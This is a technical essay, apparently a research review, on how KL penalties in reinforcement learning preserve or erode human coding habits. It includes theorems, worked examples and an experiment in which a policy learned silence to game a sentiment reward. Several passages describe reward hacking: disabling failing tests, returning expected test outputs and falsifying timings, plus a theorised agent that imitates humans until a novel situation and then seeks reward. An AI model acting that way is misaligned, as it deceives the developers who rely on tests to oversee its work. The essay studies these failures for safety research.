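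Other research finds too many conditions instead of too few. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites studies in which generated code had more branching per line than human code, and in which the most common signs of poor design were redundant steps, duplication and unnecessary conditionals. A model could both leave out checks that a programmer would include and add unnecessary ones.

Some of these habits come from the training data. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports that models wrote better code after fine-tuning on examples from which the researchers had removed signs of poor design. This is more direct evidence than a comparison with human code, because the researchers changed the data and saw the habits change as a result. However, they changed the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data.

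### Base models against post-trained models

Finding out when in training a model acquires a habit requires running the same test on the base model and its post-trained version. No one appears to have published such a comparison for edit size, idiomatic style or exception handling.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) is the closest study to a test of style matching, but it measures correctness. It compares base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned versions were generally better at completing code from a written description, but often worse at infilling, where a model writes a missing piece from the code on both sides of it. The study concludes that this tuning makes models depend more on natural language and somewhat worse at infilling. That could also weaken their ability to match a project's style, but the study did not test this.

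*The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a small study of prose, compared essays by the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten topics. The base model used 28 pieces of Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the tuned model used five. In this case, post-training reduced a habit the base model already had.

A coding version could use the base model, the fine-tuned model and the final model from one family. Base models are not trained to follow requests, so all three would get the task as an unfinished commit:

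```text
Commit message: Include the last window in window_sums

Before:
def window_sums(values, width):
    return [sum(values[i:i+width]) for i in range(len(values) - width)]

After:
```

Researchers would keep the versions that pass the tests and count the lines each one changed beyond the necessary repair. For idiomatic style, they could compare the probabilities that each model gives to two equivalent expressions, as Casalnuovo and colleagues did with simpler models. For error handling, they could count how often each model swallows exceptions after careful code, after careless code and with no preceding code. If the base model made small edits and the fine-tuned model made large ones, fine-tuning would have introduced over-editing before reinforcement learning began, and a KL penalty measured from the fine-tuned model would help preserve it.

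The choice of base model matters too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models, such as Llama, may have trained on text from other language models. A habit found in such a model might have come from another model's post-training rather than from human programmers.

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for premise 2 is uneven. There is good evidence that models copy bugs and project names, but little evidence about exception handling. There is almost none about edit size, because completion tests only have a model add code and don't let it rewrite existing code. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that a pretrained model can reproduce human conventions, along with the careless habits that appear beside them in public code. The prompt strongly affects which of these appear.

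## The mathematics of the KL penalty: what stays and what shifts

Under the fourth premise, the KL penalty keeps the policy near a model that has the conventions. For an ideal optimiser, "near" has an exact meaning, because the penalised objective has a single best policy with a short formula. This formula fully supports the argument when a convention doesn't affect whether code passes the tests, but it also shows that the penalty protects a convention much less when breaking it helps code pass.

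### The best policy

Take a single task, so that $x$ drops out of the notation. As a sum over all possible outputs, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now build a new distribution. Multiply the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

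$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective makes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting a derivative to zero.

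Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. This interpretation separates the problem of choosing the target distribution from the problem of getting a model to match it. Training can therefore fail to preserve a coding convention that people want, either because the target leaves it out or because the trained policy doesn't match the target.

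Comparing any two outputs $a$ and $b$ makes $Z$ cancel as well:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

The ratio depends on only two things, the reference model's own ratio and the difference in reward.

### Outputs with equal reward

If both outputs pass the tests, the difference in reward is zero and the exponential equals 1. Their ratio is then exactly what it was in the reference model, for any positive $\beta$. Suppose the reference model fixes a bug with a small patch 30% of the time and with a large patch 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%:

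| | Small patch, passes | Large patch, passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% |

Small patches stay three times as common as large ones throughout. Every other property of the passing code also keeps its proportions, including conventions that nobody has named, because the best policy gives passing outputs the same relative probabilities as the reference model does. The argument is strongest here because it does not depend on defining or measuring good style. The best policy also keeps the reference model's bad habits in the same proportions, which matters because that model imitates people imperfectly.

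As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model. One could produce the same outputs without training by sampling from the reference model, running the tests and discarding whatever fails.

When $\beta$ is zero, all passing patches tie. Dymetman shows that all distributions over passing outputs also tie, even one that always produces the same ugly patch, so the objective doesn't favour the human mixture. Any positive $\beta$ breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model.

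In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) treat the preservation of these ratios as a defect. They want models to find varied solutions, but a correct solution that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the common ones, however small $\beta$ gets. They therefore raise the reward for good outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, which evens out the probabilities of good solutions. In the patch example, large patches would become as common as small ones. The ratios are worth keeping when they reflect something valuable, as they sometimes do for coding conventions.

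The result carries over to an idealised version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the best policy after each round of GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty. In every round, this policy's probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by one factor for all passing outputs and another for all failing ones, so the relative probabilities of passing outputs never change. The pass rate ends up higher than the reference model's.

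### When breaking the convention helps

None of this protects a convention that lowers the chance of passing. Suppose the reference model swallows exceptions in 5% of its outputs for some task. Those outputs pass 60% of the time, because a program that hides an error keeps running, and the others pass 30% of the time. The reference model's overall pass rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.315$$

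Outputs that swallow exceptions account for 0.03 of that, or 9.5% of the passing outputs. This is the share in the filtered model, and the best policy moves towards it as $\beta$ shrinks:

| $\beta$ | Pass rate | Share that swallows exceptions | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 6.6% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 77.3% | 8.0% | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 9.4% | 1.07 |
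| approaching 0 | 100% | 9.5% | 1.16 |

Dymetman shows that the filtered model's divergence from the reference model is minus the logarithm of the reference model's pass rate. The last KL figure is therefore $-\ln 0.315$, or 1.16 nats.

Training multiplies the odds of the bad habit by the ratio of the two pass rates, which gives its final share. Swallowing exceptions doubles the chance of passing, so odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19. That is a real loss, but the policy still handles exceptions properly in about nine outputs out of ten. The argument still roughly holds as long as following the convention lowers the pass rate by only a modest factor.

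On hard tasks, however, the factor can be enormous. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 0.1% of the time, and the reference model has a 0.05% chance of test gaming, meaning that it passes the tests without doing what the task asks, for instance by detecting the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Of all its outputs, 0.05% then pass by gaming and almost 0.1% pass honestly. Filtering for passing outputs therefore raises gaming from one in 2,000 outputs to about one in three, with a KL divergence of 6.5 nats from the reference model. If no honest attempt ever passes, all of the filtered model's outputs are gaming, and the divergence is 7.6 nats.

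A larger $\beta$ reduces gaming here, but only by lowering the pass rate. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy on the hard task passes 18% of the time and games the tests in 6% of its outputs, so gaming still accounts for a third of the passes. On the exception task, the same $\beta$ allowed a pass rate of 98.6%, so a setting that barely restrains the policy on an easy task can restrain it strongly on a hard one. Dymetman makes a related point about models of different strength. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

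GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which removes much of the KL penalty's restraint on hard tasks. With a pass rate of $p$, the gap in scaled reward between passing and failing is about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of 1. At a pass rate of 0.15%, as on the hard task, the gap is about 26. In Mroueh's idealised version, the first round is therefore equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 26, and the policy would go almost directly to passing every time, with a third of its outputs gaming the tests. A real run would move less smoothly, since most groups of, say, 16 samples would contain no passing output and give no reward signal.

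### What a habit costs

Any change of habit adds at least a certain amount to the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model shows some habit in a share $q$ of its outputs and the policy shows it in a share $s$. The cheapest way to get from $q$ to $s$ is to change nothing else, and it costs

$$s \ln\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

| Change | Minimum cost in nats |
|---|---|
| A 5% habit rises to half of outputs | 0.83 |
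| A 5% habit becomes universal | 3.0 |
| A 1% habit becomes universal | 4.6 |
| A 30% habit disappears | 0.36 |
| A 95% habit disappears | 3.0 |

Ziegler and colleagues let their policy for cheerful text move 10 nats from the original model. That is enough for a behavior found in one of every 22,000 of the reference model's outputs to appear in all of them. It is also enough to eliminate 28 unrelated good habits, each present in 30% of outputs, because the KL divergences for independent habits add up.

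The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, dropping a good habit present in 30% of outputs lowers the reward by 0.036, so a policy gains from dropping it if that raises the pass rate by more than 3.6 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.36 points. The penalty gives solid protection only to habits the reference model nearly always follows, such as the coherent English of the early experiments.

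### Why good habits vanish cheaply

Making a 30% habit universal would incur a KL penalty of 1.2 nats, more than three times the penalty for erasing it, because the KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs. An output that the policy never produces has zero weight in that average, however often the reference model produces it. Erasing the habit therefore adds to the penalty only by making every other output more probable by a factor of $1/0.7$, which has a logarithm of 0.36.

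Measuring the divergence in the other direction, with the average taken over the reference model's outputs, gives a very different picture. People call the usual penalty reverse KL and this other one forward KL. Here is what each charges as a 30% habit declines:

| Share falls from 30% to | Reverse KL (the usual penalty) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 2.15 |
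| 0 | 0.36 | infinite |

Next-token training uses the forward direction of the KL divergence. As Lambert explains for supervised fine-tuning, the samples come from the data, so the loss becomes very large wherever the data contain something to which the model assigns almost no probability. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to cover every human habit in the data, while the KL penalty in reinforcement learning mostly discourages the policy from adopting behaviour that the reference model rarely produces. The penalty is thus better suited to keeping out strange behaviour than to preserving good behaviour that was only fairly common.

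Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the field has overlooked alternatives to reverse KL that could help preserve diversity and skills. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the variety of good outputs that survives depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of rewards relative to reference probabilities, and less on the direction.

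A result in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) supports them. The paper treats a policy as a choice among strategies, each with its own average reward, and shows that one strategy can receive nearly all the probability under a forward KL penalty too. In the exception example, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 and $\beta = 0.01$, the paper's bound implies that at most 3.2% of outputs would have careful error handling. Forward KL would stop the convention from disappearing entirely, but it would still be rare.

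### One choice in a long trajectory

The KL divergence adds up differences in log-probability token by token. For an agent, the sum covers only the tokens the agent writes, since the results of its commands come from the computer.

Suppose that in a trajectory of 20,000 such tokens, the agent decides once whether to report an exception or swallow it. If the reference model swallows it 5% of the time and the policy always does, the sum rises by 3.0 nats, or 0.00015 nats per token averaged over the trajectory. A policy that handles the exception properly but words everything a little differently, at 0.001 nats per token, has an average almost seven times higher and a total of 20 nats. A developer watching a chart of the per-token average would worry about the harmless policy and probably miss the harmful change.

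*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes the same imbalance in a different setting, where a model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The KL from changing the reasoning throughout grows with the reasoning's length, so changing only the short final answer is a "low-cost shortcut". The proposed method leaves the answer out of training so that the model cannot take this shortcut.

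This suggests that the penalty does not protect the three conventions equally. Idiomatic style involves a choice on almost every line, so abandoning it should add to the penalty almost every time. Reporting an error, in code or in a closing message, may depend on only a handful of tokens. When an agent over-edits, most of the tokens in a 60-line patch may add almost nothing to the penalty, because once the policy has written the opening lines of a rewrite, the reference model would probably continue it too. The divergence is large only where the rewrite begins.

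The KL penalty for a lapse also shrinks with repetition, because the reference model's predictions depend on the code the policy has already written. In the invented example from the previous section, with careful and careless projects, the reference model assigns a 20% chance to the first swallowed exception in a file, 40% to the second once the first is in context, and 55% to the third. A policy that always swallows exceptions therefore incurs a penalty of 1.61 nats for the first, 0.92 for the second and 0.60 for the third.

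### What training does instead

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one exactly. It also treats each task separately. These assumptions don't hold in real training, and the 9.5% in the exception example depends heavily on them.

To reach 9.5%, the policy has to learn which of its careful solutions will pass and write only those. Suppose instead that it can learn only how often to swallow exceptions, and that within each habit its outputs pass at the same rates as before. The same derivation then applies to the two habits, with their average rewards of 0.6 and 0.3:

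$$\frac{\text{share that swallows}}{\text{share that reports}} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\; e^{(0.6 - 0.3)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the share is 6.6%, the same as before. It rises to 51% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% with $\beta = 0.05$, and approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero. A policy that cannot get better at the task can raise its pass rate only by changing its habits, so it changes them as far as the penalty allows. A real model falls in between, since training does improve its solutions, but 9.5% is the optimistic end of the range.

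Dymetman argues more generally that if the policy cannot represent the filtered model, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model as $\beta$ shrinks. In a small example, the outputs are sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match pass. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. With $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. That left about 3% for all other sequences, including the other six that pass, which have almost half the probability in the filtered model. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on a single sequence.

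The penalty was active throughout, and other policies with the same memory limit stayed much closer to the filtered model. A policy with full memory also collapsed in this way when training started from the reference model with a very small $\beta$, but starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ reduced the problem considerably. Language models are far more capable than this toy policy, so the example shows a possible mechanism but is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in practice.

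*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of GRPO without a KL penalty to study how outputs change during training. It sorts outputs into good and bad and defines $J$ as the pass rate of good outputs minus the pass rate of bad ones (unrelated to the objective $J(\pi)$ above). The share of bad outputs falls to zero if $J$ is positive, rises to 100% if $J$ is negative, and stays the same if $J$ is zero. The theory concerns correct and incorrect code, but one can apply it to conventions by counting careful error handling as good. In the exception example, $J$ is then $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$, so swallowed exceptions would rise to 100% of outputs.

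They tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

Under the same theory, when several outputs are equally good, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others, because the algorithm samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. In the patch example, small patches would go from three quarters of the passing outputs to all of them. Without a penalty, then, training can make a convention universal or eliminate it, even when the reward doesn't depend on it. The outcome depends on whether the reference model usually followed the convention.

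*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces this kind of collapse to maximising average reward. According to the paper, a KL penalty only counters the pressure towards collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully for it to work.

However, Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues which found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model, even though many others would score as well, because it learns from the model's own samples. Training therefore need not drift at random when the objective is flat. Conventions might survive even with $\beta$ at zero, when there is no KL penalty to preserve them.

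The assumption of separate tasks fails because the model uses the same parameters for every task. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the effect of a training update into two parts. The first depends on how similar the model's internal representations of two contexts are. If these similarities are never negative, this part spreads the effect of rewarding a token in one context to every other context, even unrelated ones, and raises that token more than any other. Average similarity was about 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, which makes the condition of no negative similarities plausible. The second part of the update is more selective and can counteract this spread.

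In the formula for a single task, a habit becomes more common only where it helps to pass that task's tests. But a model uses the same parameters across tasks, so a fallback that earns reward on a few hard tasks could also become more common on easy ones, where more careful code would have passed just as often.

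## Why staying close to an imitation of humans is not staying close to humans

The formula for the best policy takes the reference model as given, but that model is only an estimate of how people write code. The argument requires the policy to stay close to how people actually write it. When closeness is measured by KL divergence, a policy can be close to a good imitation of human coding and still not be at all close to human coding itself.

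### Two small divergences and an infinite one

If two towns each lie within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. This is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a two-line proof. Write $h$ for the humans, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model that imitates them and $\pi$ for the policy. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, all three of these can hold at once:

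$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, h) = \infty$$

Suppose there are two actions and humans never take one of them. Let the imitator and the policy both take that action with probability $\varepsilon/2$ (or one half, if $\varepsilon$ is above 1). The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero because they are identical. The humans' divergence from the imitator is $-\ln(1 - \varepsilon/2)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The policy's divergence from the humans is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that humans never take.

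The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the divergences are finite. Suppose programmers disable a failing test once in a million tasks, and the imitator does so once in a thousand. The humans' divergence from the imitator is then about 0.001 nats, so next-token training would hardly correct the error. A policy that always disables the test diverges from the imitator by 6.9 nats but from the humans by 13.8.

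Next-token training keeps the humans' divergence from the imitator small, and the KL penalty does the same for the policy's divergence. Neither limits the policy's divergence from the humans.

### Why an imitator leaves room for strange behaviour

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to expect such gaps. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable way a person might behave. Each candidate starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest program, and the weight then rises or falls depending on how well the candidate predicts what people do. This method, Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical ideal of open-minded reasoning that favors simple explanations.

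Now suppose a situation arises that has never come up before. One candidate holds that the person is careful everywhere. Its twin holds that the person is careful until this situation arises, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can separate them. The twin differs only in having a longer program. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the twins together hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief, and a policy that behaves like them has a divergence of at most

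$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

That is about 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.) The extra instructions have to recognise the new situation, compute the reward, set a target for it and search for a plan to reach it. If these instructions took 20 bits, the twins would hold about a millionth of the belief, and the policy could switch to seeking reward with a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats.

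The policy incurs this penalty only once, however long it runs afterwards. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest new situation still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could therefore imitate people until something simple and new happened, and then behave differently.

But twenty bits is unrealistically few. Even a compact 100-byte program has 800 bits, which puts the bound at about 550 nats. A limit of 10 or 20 nats over an agent's whole lifetime might well prevent the switch, but a per-token limit would not, because 550 nats spread over a million tokens is less than 0.001 nats each. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists. Training would still have to find it, and the policy does harm only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome, which Cohen and colleagues think is likely when the reward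 is imperfect.

This problem is not specific to KL divergence. Under total variation distance, another common measure, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise reward, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the humans. KL divergence at least guarantees that the policy never does anything the reference model would never do, but a cautious imitator rules out very little.

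### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B to write a chat between a teacher and a student. A policy built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that score was the policy's reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

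The researchers first tried a fixed KL coefficient. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too weak to matter, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. They then built the policy so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. It used most of its budget in the first few exchanges. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy could not guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of its budget to make silence more likely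 and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one from the model with the smaller KL budget (the base model has none):

| Comparison | Smaller budget judged better | Smaller budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

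A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a policy to show a habit in every conversation when the imitator shows it in only one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly meets remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real people than from the imitator. Their guess is sensible, but they did not check it against Mixtral's training data.

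They also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the allowance per token. Despite the smaller allowance, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20, since more of the episode came after the switch to silence. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

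The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because its policy learned to collect much less reward. It also leaves part of the theory untested. In the theorem, the strange behaviour is simple because "maximise the reward" has a short description, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. Cohen and colleagues say current base models and training methods are too weak to show the theorised failure exactly. But their experiment shows that training with a KL limit can amplify a simple behaviour to which the imitator still gave some probability.

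### Where a coding agent's imitator knows least

The published version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that all leading language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base model. That is too strong, since Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues had already used fine-tuned reference models. But a fine-tuned model is still an imitator, so the paper's reasoning also applies to it.

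Applying this to coding agents is an inference, because the experiment involved no code. Public repositories contain many finished functions, so an imitator can predict with little uncertainty how people write a loop. They contain far fewer records of which commands people ran, what the commands printed, and what people did after a test failed for the twelfth time. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trains models on recorded agent sessions, describes a "distribution mismatch" between ordinary training data and the work agents do. If the theorem's logic holds in practice, the KL penalty should be weakest in the middle of a long session. After twelve failures, an agent could edit the test configuration to skip the failing test, and the reference model's training data would contain little evidence that people don't do this.

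Results in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) fit this picture. The researchers studied agents that used a search engine or a Python interpreter, and measured their token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, often above its level at the start of the task, and search results raised it more than Python output did.

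Later work suggests the pattern is less general. In *ProCredit* (2026), how long the rise after a tool error lasted depended on the model's size and training, and in a nine-billion-parameter model it had mostly faded within 120 tokens. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports that the trend over successive tool calls depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Entropy fell steadily in one harness, but in another it peaked partway through the unsuccessful attempts.

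Entropy is also an imperfect measure of how much room a policy has to do something no person would. It is high when a model can't predict what a person would do next, which does leave such room, but it is also high when a person could merely phrase the same step in many ways. A better test would measure the probability that a base model, given real agent sessions, assigns to specific actions that programmers avoid, such as skipping a failing test.

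Developers are now filling the gap with data from other agents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trains base models on more than a million agent trajectories, about 39 billion tokens, recorded in tools such as Codex and Claude Code. Its filters remove some shortcuts, including cases where an agent found the solution in the Git history. This training makes the models more familiar with long sessions, but they learn about them from other agents. A KL penalty towards such a model would keep the policy close to those earlier agents in situations where human examples are scarce.

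The theorem also matters more for behaviour that people hardly ever show, such as tampering with the program that runs the tests, because imperfect imitation adds that risk. Human repositories already contain tangled edits and swallowed exceptions, so a policy can amplify those even when the imitation is perfect.

### When the reward has extreme errors

A perfect imitator would not solve everything, because the reward can be wrong too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. What a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how often the error is enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate:

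$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Suppose the policy has probability $1/s$ of producing an output that scores above some very high value $s$. Such outputs add roughly 1 or 2 to the average reward, whatever $s$ is. The table compares the KL divergence for a heavy-tailed reward, where the reference model scores above $s$ with probability $1/s^2$, and a light-tailed one, where that probability is $e^{-s}$.

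| $s$ | How often the policy exceeds $s$ | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.000013 | 1.00 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the same gain in reward requires less and less KL divergence as the policy shifts toward rarer outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if heavy-tailed errors dominate the reward, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward, a KL divergence close to zero, and no more true value than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

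With a light-tailed reward, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues think that independence usually fails in practice, and they give an example where the true value stops improving without it. The errors in this example are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in outputs of middling quality. Selecting for extreme reward therefore picks out those outputs, and the true value ends up no better than average.

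Kwa and colleagues also measured two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The rewards looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would let a policy gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rare extreme rewards. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked.

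A test reward cannot meet the heavy-tailed condition because it never exceeds 1. The probability of exceeding 1 or any higher value is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by $e^{tx}$. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. By Pinsker's inequality, raising the pass rate by 10 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats. But their stronger guarantee does not cover test rewards, because it assumes a continuous reward and an unlimited true value. A model can also still game the tests, as in the earlier example of a hard task.

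The heavy-tailed case could return if developers replaced pass-or-fail rewards with an open-ended score. For example, if the reward were a program's measured speed-up, code that falsified the timing might appear to run millions of times faster. Developers could cap the score, though Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap distorts the reward when huge gains are real.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead changes the penalty to the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio of the probabilities rather than its logarithm. It applies this penalty to the situations a policy reaches rather than the actions it takes. For the heavy-tailed rewards in the table, the chi-squared divergence would be 0.82 in the top row and about 1 in the others, so a policy could no longer get the same gain at a lower penalty by turning to rarer outputs. The paper proves that optimising a flawed reward with this penalty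 can improve the true reward, and reports that it worked better than the usual penalty in several test environments.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL penalty and replace the imitator. Their candidate comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible theories about how the human behaves and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the human what to do. Here is an invented example with two theories:

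| | Small patch | Large patch | Disable the test | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 70% | 30% | 0 | |
| Theory B | 50% | 49% | 1% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0 | 20% |

An ordinary imitator that gave equal weight to both theories would disable the test 0.5% of the time, so a policy that always disabled it would have a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator. With the pessimistic imitator, the divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues sum up this principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the set of theories includes the true account of the human, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so keeping the first small also keeps the second small, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

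The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops to ask for help. The 2022 paper proves that these requests become rarer over time, though they may never end. In its toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to clients who quit if the suggestions don't suit them. It starts with about half a million theories and makes roughly 12,300 recommendations. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the time, and no client quit.

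No one can yet build this imitator at the scale of a language model, because the exact method is intractable. The proof also assumes that the true account of the human is among the theories. Comparing several trained models might approximate the method, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. Even a perfect version would do little to preserve conventions that people often break, because a policy can drop those with only a small KL penalty.

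In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One commenter gave the example of curing malaria, which deserves a high reward even if some of the steps look like nothing a person would try. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection and claim only that their approach could lead to "decently-superhuman performance". Another commenter suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the agent's behaviour would also have to look normal. For code, a summary like "disabled the failing test" might stand out even where the individual tokens did not.

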